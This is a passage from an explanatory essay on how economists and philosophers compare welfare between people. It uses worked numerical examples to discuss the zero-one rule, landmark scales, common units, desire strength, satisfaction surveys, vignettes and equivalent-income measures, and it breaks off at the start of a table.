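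So far this isn't absurd, since Iris has nearly everything she wants and Conrad doesn't. But suppose Conrad inherits a mansion, which raises him to 0.85, and Iris ruins her knee, which lowers her to 0.9. According to the zero-one rule, Iris is still better off, even though she is limping and in pain. The economist Peter Hammond complained that the rule rewards greed. If a government wanted to bring everyone to 90% of their maximum, it would have to give Conrad one or two provinces, while Iris would need no help with her knee. John Rawls added that, on this rule, an effective way to raise welfare would be to teach people simple, easily satisfied desires. The rule also penalises imagination, since Iris's score falls if she reads a novel and realises that a life could be even better than hers at the cottage.

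Hausman accepts all of this and rejects the theory. He argues that if welfare is preference satisfaction, we have to compare people by the zero-one rule. But the rule gives unacceptable answers, and we can't do without comparisons, so welfare isn't preference satisfaction.

Robert Nozick's utility monster, an objection to utilitarianism, is another test of the zero-one rule. The monster gains far more from any resource than other people lose by giving it up, so a utilitarian would have to let it have everything. The rule limits the monster's claim by rescaling its utilities, which may run from 0 to a million, to run from 0 to 1 like everybody else's. If taking the monster from its worst life to its best would send two ordinary people from their best lives to their worst, total welfare would then fall by 1.

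This rule is attractive as a way of sharing power, but as a claim about welfare it rules out by definition the possibility that one creature has more to gain or lose than another. Grilo objects that, under the rule, taking a bacterium from its worst state to its best would be as good as doing the same for a human. David Mathers, replying to the post, says this follows only if bacteria have preferences in the morally relevant sense, but he accepts that the rule probably gives humans and animals equal weight. An animal whose only preference is a mild one for shade over sun would then gain as much from moving into the shade as Iris would from going from her worst life to her best.

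### Does the theory really require the zero-one rule?

Hausman discusses an analogy that shows why the rule is strange. Suppose chemists have thermometers with no common scale, and mark each liquid's freezing point as 0 and its boiling point as 1. Ethanol freezes at about −114°C and boils at about 78°C, so at 20°C it scores 0.7, while water at the same temperature scores 0.2, even though the ethanol isn't any hotter. Hausman replies that the ethanol would be hotter if "hot" meant "far along the way from freezing to boiling", and that the chemists need a better concept. He thinks people who define welfare as preference satisfaction need a better concept too.

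Sevilla (2009), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence*, raises a similar difficulty. He imagines that John has his best option and is depressed, while someone else has theirs and is happy. The zero-one rule implies that they are equally well off. This is a good objection to the version Sevilla is attacking, in which preferences are just patterns of choice and the options don't include people's moods. A theorist who counts moods among the things John has preferences about can reply that an option that leaves him depressed is unlikely to be the best he can conceive of.

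Ruth Weintraub's *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note* (1996) denies that Hausman has shown the zero-one rule to be the only possible one. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord also think their own rules prove him wrong. But the existence of other rules isn't enough to refute him. Under equal variance, Ann gains 2.38 by going from her worst option to her best, while Ben gains only 2. Hausman would ask what the extra 0.38 is, since both have gone from no satisfaction to complete satisfaction.

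The weaker point in Hausman's argument is the phrase "extent of satisfaction". A preference-satisfaction theorist need only hold that one state is better for Jill than another just when she prefers it, which doesn't imply anything about whether Jill's best life is as good as Ira's. Rossi (2006), in *Two Platitudes About Interpersonal Comparisons*, points out that even if two people's preferences have the same zero-one score, the evidence is consistent with one person's strongest preference being ten times as intense as the other's. Hausman can reply that such intensity has no place in the theory. But even if we have no grounds for calling Ira better off than Jill, it doesn't follow that they are equally well off, because there may be no fact about how their welfare compares.

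Hausman argues that people at the top of their preference rankings are equally well off. Suppose Jill is at the top of her ranking, then comes to have exactly Ira's preferences and is at the top of that ranking too. She is now as well off as Ira is at the top. If her welfare hasn't changed, she must have been as well off as that before. But her preferences being completely satisfied before and after the change shows that her welfare stayed the same only if complete satisfaction always amounts to the same level of welfare, which is what the argument is supposed to establish.

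The theorist can reject the zero-one rule, but then has no way to compare Ira and Jill, and we already had reason to think that a theory that recovers no comparisons at all is false. Hausman's case against the theory therefore still holds in a milder form, unless the theorist can add something that fixes the scale. Weintraub also objects that if a theory of welfare has to yield morally acceptable comparisons, some plausible rivals to the preference theory will fail too. That may be true, but the preference theory would still have the problem.

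### A high point and a low point

Adler has proposed a scale that doesn't depend on the best and worst lives anyone can imagine. In Adler and Decancq's account, an "ethical deliberator", someone trying to judge everyone's welfare, accepts two principles.

- **Lottery deference.** Between lotteries over lives that all involve the same preferences, the better lottery is the one those preferences favour.
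- **Risk neutrality.** If a life has welfare *w*, it is exactly as good as an even chance of *w* + *d* and *w* − *d*, for any amount *d*.

Together, these imply that the welfare of someone with attributes *a* and preferences *R* is

*w(a, R)* = *s* × *u(a)* + *t*,

where *u* is a vNM utility function for *R*, and *s* (which must be positive) and *t* are numbers that the deliberator chooses separately for each set of preferences. To choose them, Adler suggests finding a *high* situation and a *low* one such that everyone in the high situation is equally well off whatever their preferences, and so is everyone in the low one. If we call these levels 1 and 0, then

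*w(a, R)* = (*u(a)* − *u(low)*) / (*u(high)* − *u(low)*).

Suppose the low situation is a short life of constant pain, and the high one is a long and healthy life with plenty of money and free time. Paul's utilities are 0 for the low situation, 10 for the high one and 8 for painting in poverty. Rob's are 100 for the low situation, 200 for the high one and 190 for prospering at the bank. If we rescale both so that the low situation is 0 and the high one is 1, Paul scores 0.8 and Rob scores 0.9, so Rob is slightly better off. *Fair Utilitarianism* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2021) describes the same general method, with a "good" option set at one and a "bad" option at zero. The zero-one rule is the special case that uses the best and worst options. With more ordinary landmarks, Iris can read novels without becoming worse off, and a person whose life is better than the high situation scores more than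 1.

Risk is the more controversial part of this approach. Suppose two people rank all lives in the same order, but one is cautious and the other likes to gamble. The cautious person would give up a middling life only for a 90% chance of the high situation, while the gambler would accept 50%. The same middling life then scores 0.9 for the cautious person and 0.5 for the gambler. Critics object that no risk is left once we have specified how a life goes, so attitudes to risk shouldn't affect how good it is.

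Adler replies that people constantly must choose without knowing what will happen, and that a theory of welfare should imply which choice is better for them. He adds the plausible principle that two lotteries are equally good if they give the same chances of the same levels of welfare. Suppose we ignored attitudes to risk and assigned the cautious person and the gambler the same welfare in every life. A lottery with a 70% chance of the high situation and a 30% chance of the low one would then be as good for the cautious person as for the gambler, and so would the middling life. But by lottery deference, the middling life is better than the lottery for the cautious person and worse than it for the gambler, which is a contradiction. The argument is sound if we accept lottery deference, but a critic who thinks that people can be too timid or too reckless for their own good may not accept it.

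Even if we accept both principles, they leave *s* and *t* completely open. All the comparisons between Paul and Rob come from the judgement that the two landmarks are equally good for everyone. That judgement seems plausible for the low landmark. For the high one, suppose the deliberator chose a long, healthy and rich life with little free time. Rob, who doesn't care about free time, still gives this life 200, but Paul gives it only 7. Paul the painter now scores 8/7, or about 1.14, and is better off than Rob. To choose between this high landmark and the original one, the deliberator has to decide how much free time matters to a good life, and people with different values disagree about that. Adler can answer that some judgements of this kind, such as the one about the life of pain, are much more plausible than others. But they are the deliberator's judgements, and they aren't part of Paul's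 or Rob's preferences.

### A common unit of measurement

Caradonna and Raines try to do without such judgements. They define a unit as a way of changing outcomes that we can describe without mentioning anyone's preferences, such as giving everybody an extra loaf of bread. Write *φ*ₜ*(x)* for outcome *x* with *t* units added. This is a common unit for a group's utilities if

*u*ᵢ*(φ*ₜ*(x))* = *u*ᵢ*(x)* + *t*

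for every person *i*, every outcome *x* and every amount *t* that it is possible to add. Adding a unit needn't mean adding a fixed quantity of anything. In one of their examples, it means increasing every good in a bundle by the same percentage.

A group's utilities have a common unit, given some technical conditions, when at every outcome some small change would raise everyone's utility at the same rate. There is no such change if Paul and Rob are dividing a fixed sum of money, because whatever helps one hurts the other. There is also none if two people have the same preferences but we assign one of them utility numbers twice as large as the other's, because any change that adds 1 to the smaller number adds 2 to the larger. Caradonna and Raines prove that when a common unit exists, a planner who compares gains in that unit, and otherwise accepts conditions like Arrow's, must rank outcomes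 by total utility.

The results about vNM utilities are the most striking. Suppose a raffle ticket will pay Paul and Rob the same prize, either $0, $100 or $1,000 each. Paul's utilities for these prizes are 0, 0.5 and 1, and Rob's are 0, 0.2 and 1. Would $100 for certain be better for the pair than a 30% chance of $1,000?

One possible unit is the gain from moving a percentage point of probability from $0 to $1,000. This adds 0.01 to both men's utilities, so we can add their numbers without rescaling, and the certain $100 has the higher total, 0.7 to 0.6. This unit yields relative utilitarianism because $0 is the worst prize and $1,000 the best. Another possible unit is the gain from moving a percentage point from $0 to $100. This adds 0.005 to Paul's utility and only 0.002 to Rob's, so we have to multiply Rob's numbers by 2.5 to make the gains equal. The gamble then has the higher total,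 1.05 to 1. Other shifts of probability give other weights, which is why Harsanyi's theorem left the weights open.

A third kind of unit multiplies the chance of every prize except the worst by the same factor, and takes the difference from the chance of the worst. This multiplies both men's expected utilities by that factor, so it adds the same amount to their logarithms. Adding the logarithms ranks options in the same order as multiplying the expected utilities, and economists call this product the Nash social welfare function. It favours the certain $100, because 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 is greater than 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

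Caradonna and Raines prove that if a group is large and varied enough, every common unit leads to a weighted sum of vNM utilities (of which relative utilitarianism is one case), the Nash function, or a combination of the two. Each additional person has to gain at the same rate as everyone else, and in a varied group hardly any way of changing the outcomes achieves this for all of them at once.

This is some support for the zero-one rule, but it depends on everyone preferring more money to less, and therefore agreeing about which prizes are best and worst. Suppose three people's zero-one utilities for three outcomes are (1, 0.5, 0), (0.5, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0). Any shift of probability that benefits the first two people equally benefits the third person 1/3 more. The zero-one rule can therefore fail Caradonna and Raines's own test for a common unit when people disagree about which outcome is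 best.

Caradonna and Raines say that theirs is "not a positive theory of utility". They claim only that a planner who uses their numbers can consistently treat everyone's gains as amounts of one thing, not that the numbers measure anything people experience. This consistency requirement is useful because it rules out many ways of adding up utilities, but it doesn't show that a unit is worth the same to everyone. Robbins's visitor could accept the arithmetic and still insist that a unit is worth ten times as much to members of his caste. The method also doesn't fix anyone's zero point, so even if we agreed on a unit, we couldn't use it to say whether Paul is better off than Rob.

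## Can the strength of desires be compared directly?

Williams opens a 2023 paper on desire with a case like this one. Two friends plan to meet and talk while they exercise. One slightly prefers running to walking, and the other can't stand running. Other things being equal, they should walk. Most people would reach this conclusion by assuming that one friend cares more than the other, without first rescaling each friend's utilities by a fixed rule. They would treat this difference as a psychological fact, like one person being in more pain than another.

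If there are such facts, they could supply the missing *k* for Paul and Rob's warehouse. Suppose Paul's preference for studios over offices is three times as strong as Rob's preference for offices over studios. Then *k* is 2/3, and the council should build the studios. We would only have to decide how strong each man's preference is, not whether art is worth more than commercial success. But no preference ranking, even one that covers lotteries, shows how strong one person's desire is compared with another's, so a theorist has to say what else makes it true that one is stronger.

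### What choices leave open

Williams begins with a deliberately simple theory of desire. An *interpretation* of a person assigns probabilities to the things they might believe and utilities to the things they might want. An interpretation is correct if it fits the person's choices, meaning that whatever they would choose has at least as much expected utility as any alternative.

This theory does not fix the zero or unit of each person's scale, just as Paul's and Rob's choices did not in the warehouse example. It therefore implies that there is no fact about which of two people wants a walk more, or whose preference for walking over running is stronger.

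Sceptics treat this result as a discovery, but Williams thinks it shows that the theory has left something out, and describes a case in which the comparison seems obvious. Bob hates running and most other things, some more than others. Another man, Bob\*, has the same pattern of desires, but all of his are higher, so he loves running and most other things. Their lives have otherwise been as similar as possible. Offered a run or an evening of television, both go running, though Bob dislikes both options and Bob\* loves both. They could make the same choices all their lives, yet Bob\* surely wants to run more than Bob does. The zero-one rule misses this difference because it gives both men the same scores for their best and worst options, and therefore the same score for running.

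### Letting feelings set the scale

On Williams's own theory, *radical interpretation*, the correct interpretation of a person must fit their choices and also make them as rational as possible, which includes giving them reasonable desires. Someone may slightly prefer granary bread to white, but it would be unreasonable for that preference to be as strong as their preference for sitting in a warm room over dying under torture. If two interpretations fit the same choices and one makes the bread preference that strong, the other is better.

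This fixes a scale, but it gives the wrong answer about Bob and Bob\*. They have the same evidence and make the same choices, so the desires it is most reasonable to attribute to one are also the most reasonable to attribute to the other.

Bob and Bob\* differ in how their lives feel. Williams therefore adds *valence*, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience or thought, to the facts that an interpretation has to fit. Under a further rule, if believing that something is the case feels good or bad to a certain degree, a rational person wants it for its own sake, or wants it not to happen, to the same degree. Someone who enjoys other people's suffering without wanting it breaks this rule, but can comply by ceasing to enjoy it. In Williams's theory, this kind of coherence mostly takes priority over having reasonable desires. The best interpretation therefore gives Bob\* strong positive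 desires to match his pleasure, and gives Bob negative ones.

This is a good answer to the claim that nothing could make such comparisons true, and it doesn't turn the preference-satisfaction theory into hedonism. Feelings determine how strongly Bob\* wants to run, but he still gets what he wants only if he runs. The answer depends on Williams's assumption that everyone's pleasant and unpleasant feelings lie on a single scale, much as everyone's colour experiences might belong to the same range. Robbins would have asked how anyone could check this, but there may be a fact here that nobody can check, as with Caesar's birthday dinner.

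A harder problem is that people's feelings often don't match what they care about. Williams discusses Sally, who devotes much of her life to fighting climate change but reacts more intensely when someone cuts in front of her in a queue. Williams replies that her stronger reaction is partly agitation, which is different from unpleasantness, and that any remaining mismatch is irrational. That may be right about Sally, but we would still be unsure how to compare her with somebody else.

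The mismatch can also come from a person's values. Suppose Paul admires calm and has trained himself not to get excited, while Rob thinks a good life is a passionate one. Rob then feels pleasure and disappointment more intensely than Paul about almost everything. On Williams's account, this counts towards Rob wanting almost everything more, and the council would have to give him extra weight in almost every decision. Paul could fairly object that he cares about painting as much as Rob cares about the bank. Williams allows the best interpretation to depart somewhat from a person's feelings, so Paul's desires might be stronger than they feel, but then something other than feelings has to determine how much stronger.

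### Counting noticeable differences

An older proposal counts the differences a person can notice. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed using as a unit the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can perceive, and treating this unit as equal for everybody. Leo Goodman and Harry Markowitz adapted the idea to preferences in 1952, and Yew-Kwang Ng defended a version of it in 1975. For preferences, a *just noticeable difference* is the smallest improvement that makes a person prefer one option to another.

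Suppose Ira and Jill share an office that is at 18°C. Ira likes it warmer and notices every half-degree change. Jill likes it cooler but notices only changes of two degrees or more. Heating the office to 22°C takes Ira up eight noticeable steps and Jill down two, so the proposal favours turning up the heating. Adding or removing thermostat settings doesn't change the number of steps, which is an advantage over the Borda count.

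Ng argued for treating the steps as equal. His principle implies that, in a group of two, a change is an improvement if one person prefers it and the other is indifferent. Suppose a change gives Ira one full step and takes slightly less than one from Jill. Jill doesn't notice the loss, so she is indifferent and the change is an improvement. The same is true if their roles are reversed. Each person's step must therefore be worth at least as much as any loss to the other that is smaller than a step, which is possible only if the steps are equal.

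Jill's unnoticed losses can add up, so the principle is less harmless than it sounds. If Ira turns the heating up from 18°C to 22°C one degree at a time, Jill notices none of the changes, yet she likes 22°C less than 18°C. To accept the principle, we must assume that each unnoticed loss matters less than the smallest gain Ira can notice. Anyone who doubts that Jill's and Ira's steps are equal will doubt this too.

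Someone who notices finer differences also doesn't necessarily benefit more. Ira may have a preference between any two temperature settings but barely care which he gets, while Jill can't tell 18°C from 19°C but feels wretched at 22°C. A defender could answer that if Ira barely cares, he wouldn't give up much else for the extra warmth, and that we can count those other things in steps too. But this only compares Ira's steps with one another. If he notices four times as many differences as Jill in everything, he still counts for four times as much in every decision.

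The method does no better with differences in values. Paul has spent his life thinking about art and can probably distinguish many grades of artistic success that look alike to Rob. Rob can do the same for careers in banking. The number of grades each man can distinguish depends on what he has paid attention to, and is a poor guide to how much he would gain from a studio or an office.

### Asking people how satisfied they are

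Surveys ask people more directly how satisfied they are with their lives overall, on a scale from 0 to 10. *What is the public's social welfare function?* (Layard and Oparina, 2026) reports that almost 90% of governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, now ask this question. People can answer by whatever standards they like, so Paul can give weight to his art and Rob to his career. If Paul answers 7 and Rob answers 6, Paul may seem better off.

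Fleurbaey, Schokkaert and Decancq (2008), in *What good is happiness?*, explain when such answers follow a person's preferences. They write satisfaction as

*σ* = *σ(f, R, A)*,

where *f* describes the person's life, including their feelings, *R* is their ranking of possible lives, and *A* is their frame of reference, which includes their aspirations and the people they compare themselves with. The answer they give also depends on passing influences, such as their mood or a wish to sound cheerful. A higher answer therefore indicates a life the person prefers only if their aspirations and these passing influences stay the same.

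Their example compares an average Icelander, who went to university, can expect to live 81.5 years and earns $36,510 a year, with an average inhabitant of Sierra Leone, who never went to school, can expect to live 41.8 years and earns $806 (Human Development Report 2007/2008). Suppose both have adapted to their circumstances and report the same satisfaction. Both may still strongly prefer the Icelander's life. If they have the same preferences, deference implies the Icelander is better off, but their satisfaction scores imply they are equally well off. Decancq, Fleurbaey and Schokkaert (2015), in *Happiness, Equivalent Incomes and Respect for Individual Preferences*, likewise conclude that satisfaction levels can conflict with people's own judgements about their lives.

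Someone who thinks welfare is the same thing as satisfaction can accept that the two are equally well off. A preference-satisfaction theorist can't, and has to treat the scores as evidence and correct them for differences in aspirations. Such a correction is at least conceivable for the Icelander and the Sierra Leonean, who want the same things. It is less clear what it would mean for Paul and Rob to have the same aspirations, since Paul hopes to paint something great and Rob hopes to run the bank.

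### Is my six the same as yours?

Even people with the same aspirations may use the numbers differently. The Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation, asks whether "my 6/10" is "the same as your 6/10". Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, gave about 3,350 online respondents calibration questions designed to have the same objective answer for everyone, so that differences in their ratings would presumably come from how they use the scale. The researchers found substantial differences in scale use, which were correlated with demographic characteristics. Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence against the simple validity of life satisfaction scales*, used long interviews to challenge the usual practice of taking the scores at face value.

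Layard and Oparina admit that comparability between people is "surely not perfect", but argue that there must be a good deal of it, since otherwise satisfaction wouldn't be substantially correlated with people's objective circumstances and behaviour. That is a reasonable defence of comparing averages for large groups, where individual differences in how people use the scale tend to cancel out. But they won't cancel out if whole groups use the scale differently, as Benjamin and colleagues' results suggest, and we can't learn much about Paul and Rob from averages.

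*Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2025) examines a separate question, whether going from 3 to 4 on a scale means as big a change as going from 7 to 8. For a 2026 revision of the paper, Kaiser and Lepinteur surveyed 1,127 people in the US and UK, who moved sliders along a line to show how far apart they took the numbers to be. On a measure that runs from 0 for even spacing to 1 for a single jump across the whole scale, the average was about 0.17. Kaiser and Lepinteur call this unevenness mild, though sliders in random positions would average only about 0.3.

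They also re-analysed more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 papers. For about a quarter of the published results on well-being, a plausible amount of uneven spacing could reverse the direction of the effect. It could also greatly change how much extra income would make up for being unemployed, which is the sort of trade-off a utilitarian needs to know. Even if two people both space the numbers evenly, one might score every life two points higher than the other does, and the slider task wouldn't reveal this.

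Researchers can look for that kind of difference with *vignettes*, short descriptions of fictional people whose lives every respondent rates. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025), for example, had participants rate the life satisfaction of fictitious characters from 0 to 10 in order to control for how each participant used the scale. Suppose Makena and Laurence both rate their own lives at 7. Makena gives one fictional character, who is ill and lonely, a 4, and gives another, who is healthy and has good friends, an 8. Laurence gives the same two characters 2 and 6. If we set the first character at 0 and the second at 1, then

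Makena scores (7 − 4) / (8 − 4) = 0.75,

Laurence scores (7 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 1.25,

and Laurence turns out to be more satisfied. The arithmetic is the same as for Adler's high and low landmarks.

The correction works only if Makena and Laurence have the same opinion of the characters' lives and differ only in the numbers they use to express it. People with different values often judge the same life differently. Suppose a vignette describes a poor but dedicated painter, and Paul rates her life at 8 while Rob rates it at 3. If we treat the gap as a difference in scale use, we will lower Paul's other ratings because he admires painters. We could avoid this by using only lives that Paul and Rob judge alike, such as a life of constant pain, but we can't tell from their answers which lives those are, because a difference in scale use can hide a difference of opinion. Or we could tell them that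 the painter is "fairly satisfied" with her life. They could then ignore her painting, but we would have to assume that they understand "fairly satisfied" in the same way, which is much like the original problem.

de Boer (2024), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, is interested in how people might come to agree in their comparisons. After looking at easy cases, where there are already grounds for agreement, de Boer takes a harder case and uses the ideas of life satisfaction and vignettes to explore how agreement might increase. More agreement would certainly be useful to a council or a health service. It would support the preference-satisfaction theory only if the judges came to agree by learning more about Paul's and Rob's preferences. They might instead have settled on a shared view of art and banking, which would tell us about the judges' values.

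### Minds like our own

All these methods are meant to compare any two people, however different they are. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, accepts that only some comparisons may be possible. If Zara and her family are safe and healthy while Juan and his are suffering in a concentration camp, Zara is better off on any account of welfare. If their circumstances are about equal, it may be impossible to say who is better off.

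Pivato argues that we can also make finer comparisons when two minds are similar, because people do this with their own past and future selves. An adult may remember enjoying the piano less as a teenager than they do now. Someone who saves money expects to benefit more from spending it later, and someone who considers therapy or a degree is choosing between future selves with different personalities. If we can compare minds as different as these, we can plausibly compare ourselves with some other people too.

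One of Pivato's models makes comparisons less precise as minds become less alike. In its simplest form, a person with utility *r*₁ is worse off than a person with utility *r*₂ only if

*r*₁ + *c* × *d* < *r*₂,

where *d* is the psychological distance between them and *c* is a constant. Suppose *c* is 2 and Paul's utility is 60. A fellow painter at a distance of 1 is better off than Paul with anything above 62. If Rob is at a distance of 10, he is better off than Paul only above 80 and worse off only below 40. Between those numbers the model gives no verdict. This might be because we don't know enough, or because there is nothing to know. Pivato compares the second possibility to relativity theory, in which some pairs of distant events have no fixed order in time.

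Rough comparisons are often good enough, as in Pivato's examples of taking money from the fabulously rich to help the destitute and paying for emergency medical care. But this model assumes that everyone's utilities share a unit and that only the zero points are uncertain. Another version fixes the zero point and lets the units vary with distance. The models show how partial comparisons can be consistent with one another, but we would still need to find the numbers for Paul and Rob.

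Comparing people through a chain of small steps can lead to contradictions, as Pivato shows in developing a proposal by Ignacio Ortuño-Ortin and John Roemer. To link Paul to Rob, for example, Paul could compare himself with a slightly more ambitious painter, who could compare herself with a gallery owner, and so on until we reach a banker. But suppose there are four types of people in a circle, each able to judge only their neighbours, and everyone agrees that the next type round is better off even with one unit less. Type 0 with 9 units is then worse off than type 1 with 8, who is worse off than type 2 with 7, who is worse off than type 3 with 6, who is worse off than type 0 with 5. So type 0 would be better off with 5 units than with 9, although people of that type prefer 9.

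Pivato proves that this can't happen if the local judgements could all be parts of a consistent set of finer comparisons, and if there are enough intermediate types to shrink any circle to a single point in small steps. The first condition is plausible if everyone along the chain perceives the same underlying facts about welfare, but much less so if their own values affect what they perceive. The slightly more ambitious painter may think she is better off than Paul because she has sold more work, while Paul thinks the sales have done her no good. Although they have similar minds and know each other's circumstances, they still have a small version of Paul and Rob's disagreement.

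## Can goods or money serve as the measure?

Feelings, noticeable differences and satisfaction scores all depend on people's minds, so they are hard to compare between people. Some economists look for a common scale outside the mind, in goods or money. Laurence may not know how much Makena enjoys her dinner, but she can tell him what sum of money would be as good for her, and they can both count money.

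In what Adler and Decancq call the *equivalence approach*, we choose a set of standard situations that we can put in order without asking about anyone's preferences, such as larger and larger budgets. We then find the standard situation that a person considers exactly as good as their own, and its place in the order is that person's welfare score. This respects deference, because people who move to something they prefer also move up the order. The approach ignores how people choose between lotteries, so a cautious person and a gambler who rank all lives in the same order get the same score for the same life.

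### Budgets and bundles

Suppose Makena ranks a week's food by 3*m* + *f*, where *m* and *f* are the numbers of portions of meat and fish, and Laurence ranks it by *m* + 3*f*. Makena would give up three portions of fish for one of meat, while Laurence would give up three portions of meat for one of fish. This week Makena has 2 portions of meat and 6 of fish, which makes 12 on her formula. Laurence has 6 of meat and 1 of fish, which makes 9 on his. We can't conclude from these totals that Makena is better off, since doubling all of Laurence's numbers would represent his tastes equally well.

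*Money-metric utility* is the smallest amount of money with which a person could buy something they like at least as much as what they have. For a bundle *x*, preferences *R* and fixed reference prices *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on,

*w(x, R)* is the smallest value of *p*₁*y*₁ + *p*₂*y*₂ + … + *p*ₖ*y*ₖ among all bundles *y* that *R* ranks at least as high as *x*.

If every portion costs $1, Makena could match her week's food by spending $4 on four portions of meat, and Laurence could match his by spending $3 on three portions of fish, so Makena is better off. But if the reference price of fish is $2, Makena still needs $4 while Laurence needs $6, so he is better off, although neither their food nor their tastes have changed.

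*Ray utility* uses shares of a reference bundle *r* instead of money. A person's score is the number *λ* for which

*x* is exactly as good as *λr*, according to *R*.

If the reference bundle contains ten portions of each food, it is worth 40 on both their formulas. Makena's food is as good as 12/40 = 0.3 of the bundle, and Laurence's is as good as 9/40 = 0.225 of it. If the bundle instead contains ten portions of meat and two of fish, Makena scores 12/32 = 0.375 and Laurence scores 9/16, or about 0.56. Laurence doesn't much like meat, so it takes a larger share of a bundle that is mostly meat to match what he has.

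Fleurbaey (2008), in *Individual well-being and social welfare*, notes that both indexes can compare people with different preferences if we can justify the comparisons ethically. Makena's and Laurence's tastes determine where each of them stands on a given scale, but not which prices or bundle we should use.

### Equivalent income

Many things that people care about, such as health, have no market price. The *equivalent income* method therefore measures everything against money. Write a person's situation as (*y*, *b*), where *y* is income and *b* is everything else, and choose a reference value *b̃* for everything else. The person's equivalent income is the amount *y*\* for which

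(*y*, *b*) is exactly as good as (*y*\*, *b̃*), according to *R*.

Suppose Ann earns €3,000 a month, Ben earns €2,500, and both have the same illness. Ann would give up €1,000 a month to be healthy, but Ben would give up only €200. If good health is the reference, Ann's equivalent income is €2,000 and Ben's is €2,300, so Ben is better off. Comparing their incomes alone would miss how much more the illness bothers Ann.

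If we choose the illness as the reference instead, Ann and Ben are both already in the reference state, so their equivalent incomes are their actual incomes, and Ann is better off by €500. Both methods respect everything Ann and Ben prefer for themselves, but they give different answers about who is better off.

### Who may choose the reference?

Adler and Decancq call the choice of a reference normative and say that an ethical theory should ideally guide it. Economists have suggested that the reference bundle could contain all the resources available in a society or, in studies of poverty, the poverty threshold for each good. For money-metric utility, they have suggested market prices. If everything people cared about were for sale, the measure would then equal ordinary income.

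Fleurbaey uses free time to show that natural-looking prices can have strange results. Suppose a surgeon can earn $200 an hour and a cleaner $20. If we value each person's free time at their own wage, an hour off adds ten times as much to the surgeon's total as to the cleaner's. Equalising these totals through a tax would leave the surgeon with fewer options than the cleaner and force the surgeon to work just to pay it. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin called this a "slavery of the talented".

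Good health is easier to justify as a reference. Marc Fleurbaey and Erik Schokkaert argued in 2013 that if nobody were ill, we could compare people by income without asking what they would pay for health. In *Well-being Inequality and Preference Heterogeneity*, Decancq, Fleurbaey and Schokkaert (2016) ask why preferences should matter when we compare two people who each have the best they could want in everything except income.

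One answer is that people who care more about something can benefit more from having it. Illness may harm Ann more than Ben, but good health may also benefit her more. If good health is the reference, her greater concern for health counts only as a larger loss when she is ill, and if illness is the reference, it counts only as a larger gain when she is well. We can infer from Ann's preferences that health matters more to her, compared with money, than it does to Ben, but not whether this makes her worse off than Ben when both are ill or better off than him when both are well.

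Still, almost everybody wants to be healthy, so good health isn't an arbitrary reference. Paul and Rob want different careers, so neither career is an obvious reference for both. Suppose Paul earns €1,000 a month as a painter and would need €8,000 as a banker to be equally well off. Rob earns €6,000 as a banker and would need €10,000 as a painter. If painting is the reference, Paul scores 1,000 and Rob 10,000. If banking is the reference, Paul scores 8,000 and Rob 6,000. Each man scores higher than the other when the reference is the career he doesn't want.

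Decancq and colleagues deal with such cases by setting each person's reference to whatever that person considers best, apart from income. Paul's is painting and Rob's is banking, so Paul scores 1,000, Rob scores 6,000, and Rob counts as better off. This avoids favouring either career, but it compares the two men by income, which matters far more to Rob than to Paul. If we measured their situations in hours of free time instead, Paul might be ahead. A theorist could defend income on the grounds that people can use it to pursue almost any idea of a good life. That is a reason to care about how a society distributes money, but it doesn't show that Paul's life is going worse than Rob's.

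Comparing gains also requires choosing a scale. If we replace every equivalent income by its logarithm, everyone stays in the same order, but the gaps between them change. A rise from €2,000 to €2,100 is the same size in euros as a rise from €20,000 to €20,100, but about ten times as large in logarithms. Adler and Decancq accept that deference doesn't settle this either, and that the choice of scale is a normative judgement about gains as well as levels. Euros might be a common unit in Caradonna and Raines's sense, but that wouldn't show that a euro does everyone the same amount of good.

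### Having more and being worse off

It seems obvious that someone who has more of every good thing is better off. Fleurbaey and Trannoy (2003), in *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian*, showed that this rule conflicts with respect for people's preferences. Makena and Laurence's tastes in food are enough to produce the conflict:

1. Makena is equally well off with 2 portions of meat and 6 of fish or with 4 of meat and none of fish, because both make 12 on her formula.
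2. Laurence is equally well off with no meat and 3 portions of fish or with 6 of meat and 1 of fish, because both make 9 on his.
3. Makena with 2 of meat and 6 of fish is better off than Laurence with no meat and 3 of fish, because she has more of both.
4. Laurence with 6 of meat and 1 of fish is better off than Makena with 4 of meat and no fish, because he has more of both.

Together, these imply that Makena with 2 of meat and 6 of fish is better off than Makena with 4 of meat and no fish, but she is indifferent between the two. The cycle resembles the one about Olga and Neil, except that it doesn't require anyone to have an opinion about what it would be like to be somebody else.

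We can avoid cycles by applying the rule only along one path. Suppose we compare people directly only when each has as much meat as fish. Makena's food is as good for her as 3 portions of each, since 3 × 3 + 3 = 12. Laurence's is as good for him as 2.25 portions of each, since 2.25 + 3 × 2.25 = 9. Makena is therefore better off. No cycle can arise, because everyone has a single place on the path. Ray utility works this way. The equivalent income method also uses a path, along which only income varies.

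The drawback is that Makena, with 4 portions of meat and no fish, now counts as better off than Laurence, who has more of both (6 of meat and 1 of fish). Decancq and Neumann (2014), in *Does the Choice of Well-Being Measure Matter Empirically?*, explain that someone who does better in every respect may still care more about the hardships that remain. This is plausible for Laurence, who has mostly food he doesn't much like. It is less plausible for someone who is richer and healthier than his neighbour but counts as worse off because he minds a stiff knee so much. He resembles Conrad, whose wish for an empire made him badly off under the zero-one rule. Weighing health and income the same way for everybody would avoid this result, but it would overrule some people's judgements about their own lives.

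### Taking from the rich

Decancq and colleagues describe the conflict in terms of transfers. If one person has more of everything than another, it seems to be an improvement for the first to give some goods to the second, as long as the giver still has at least as much of everything. It also seems to be an improvement if everyone gets something they prefer. With Makena and Laurence's tastes, a series of changes that these two principles count as improvements can lead back to the original distribution.

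| Arrangement | Makena's meat and fish | Laurence's meat and fish | Makena's formula | Laurence's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 and 8 | 1 and 3 | 17 | 10 |
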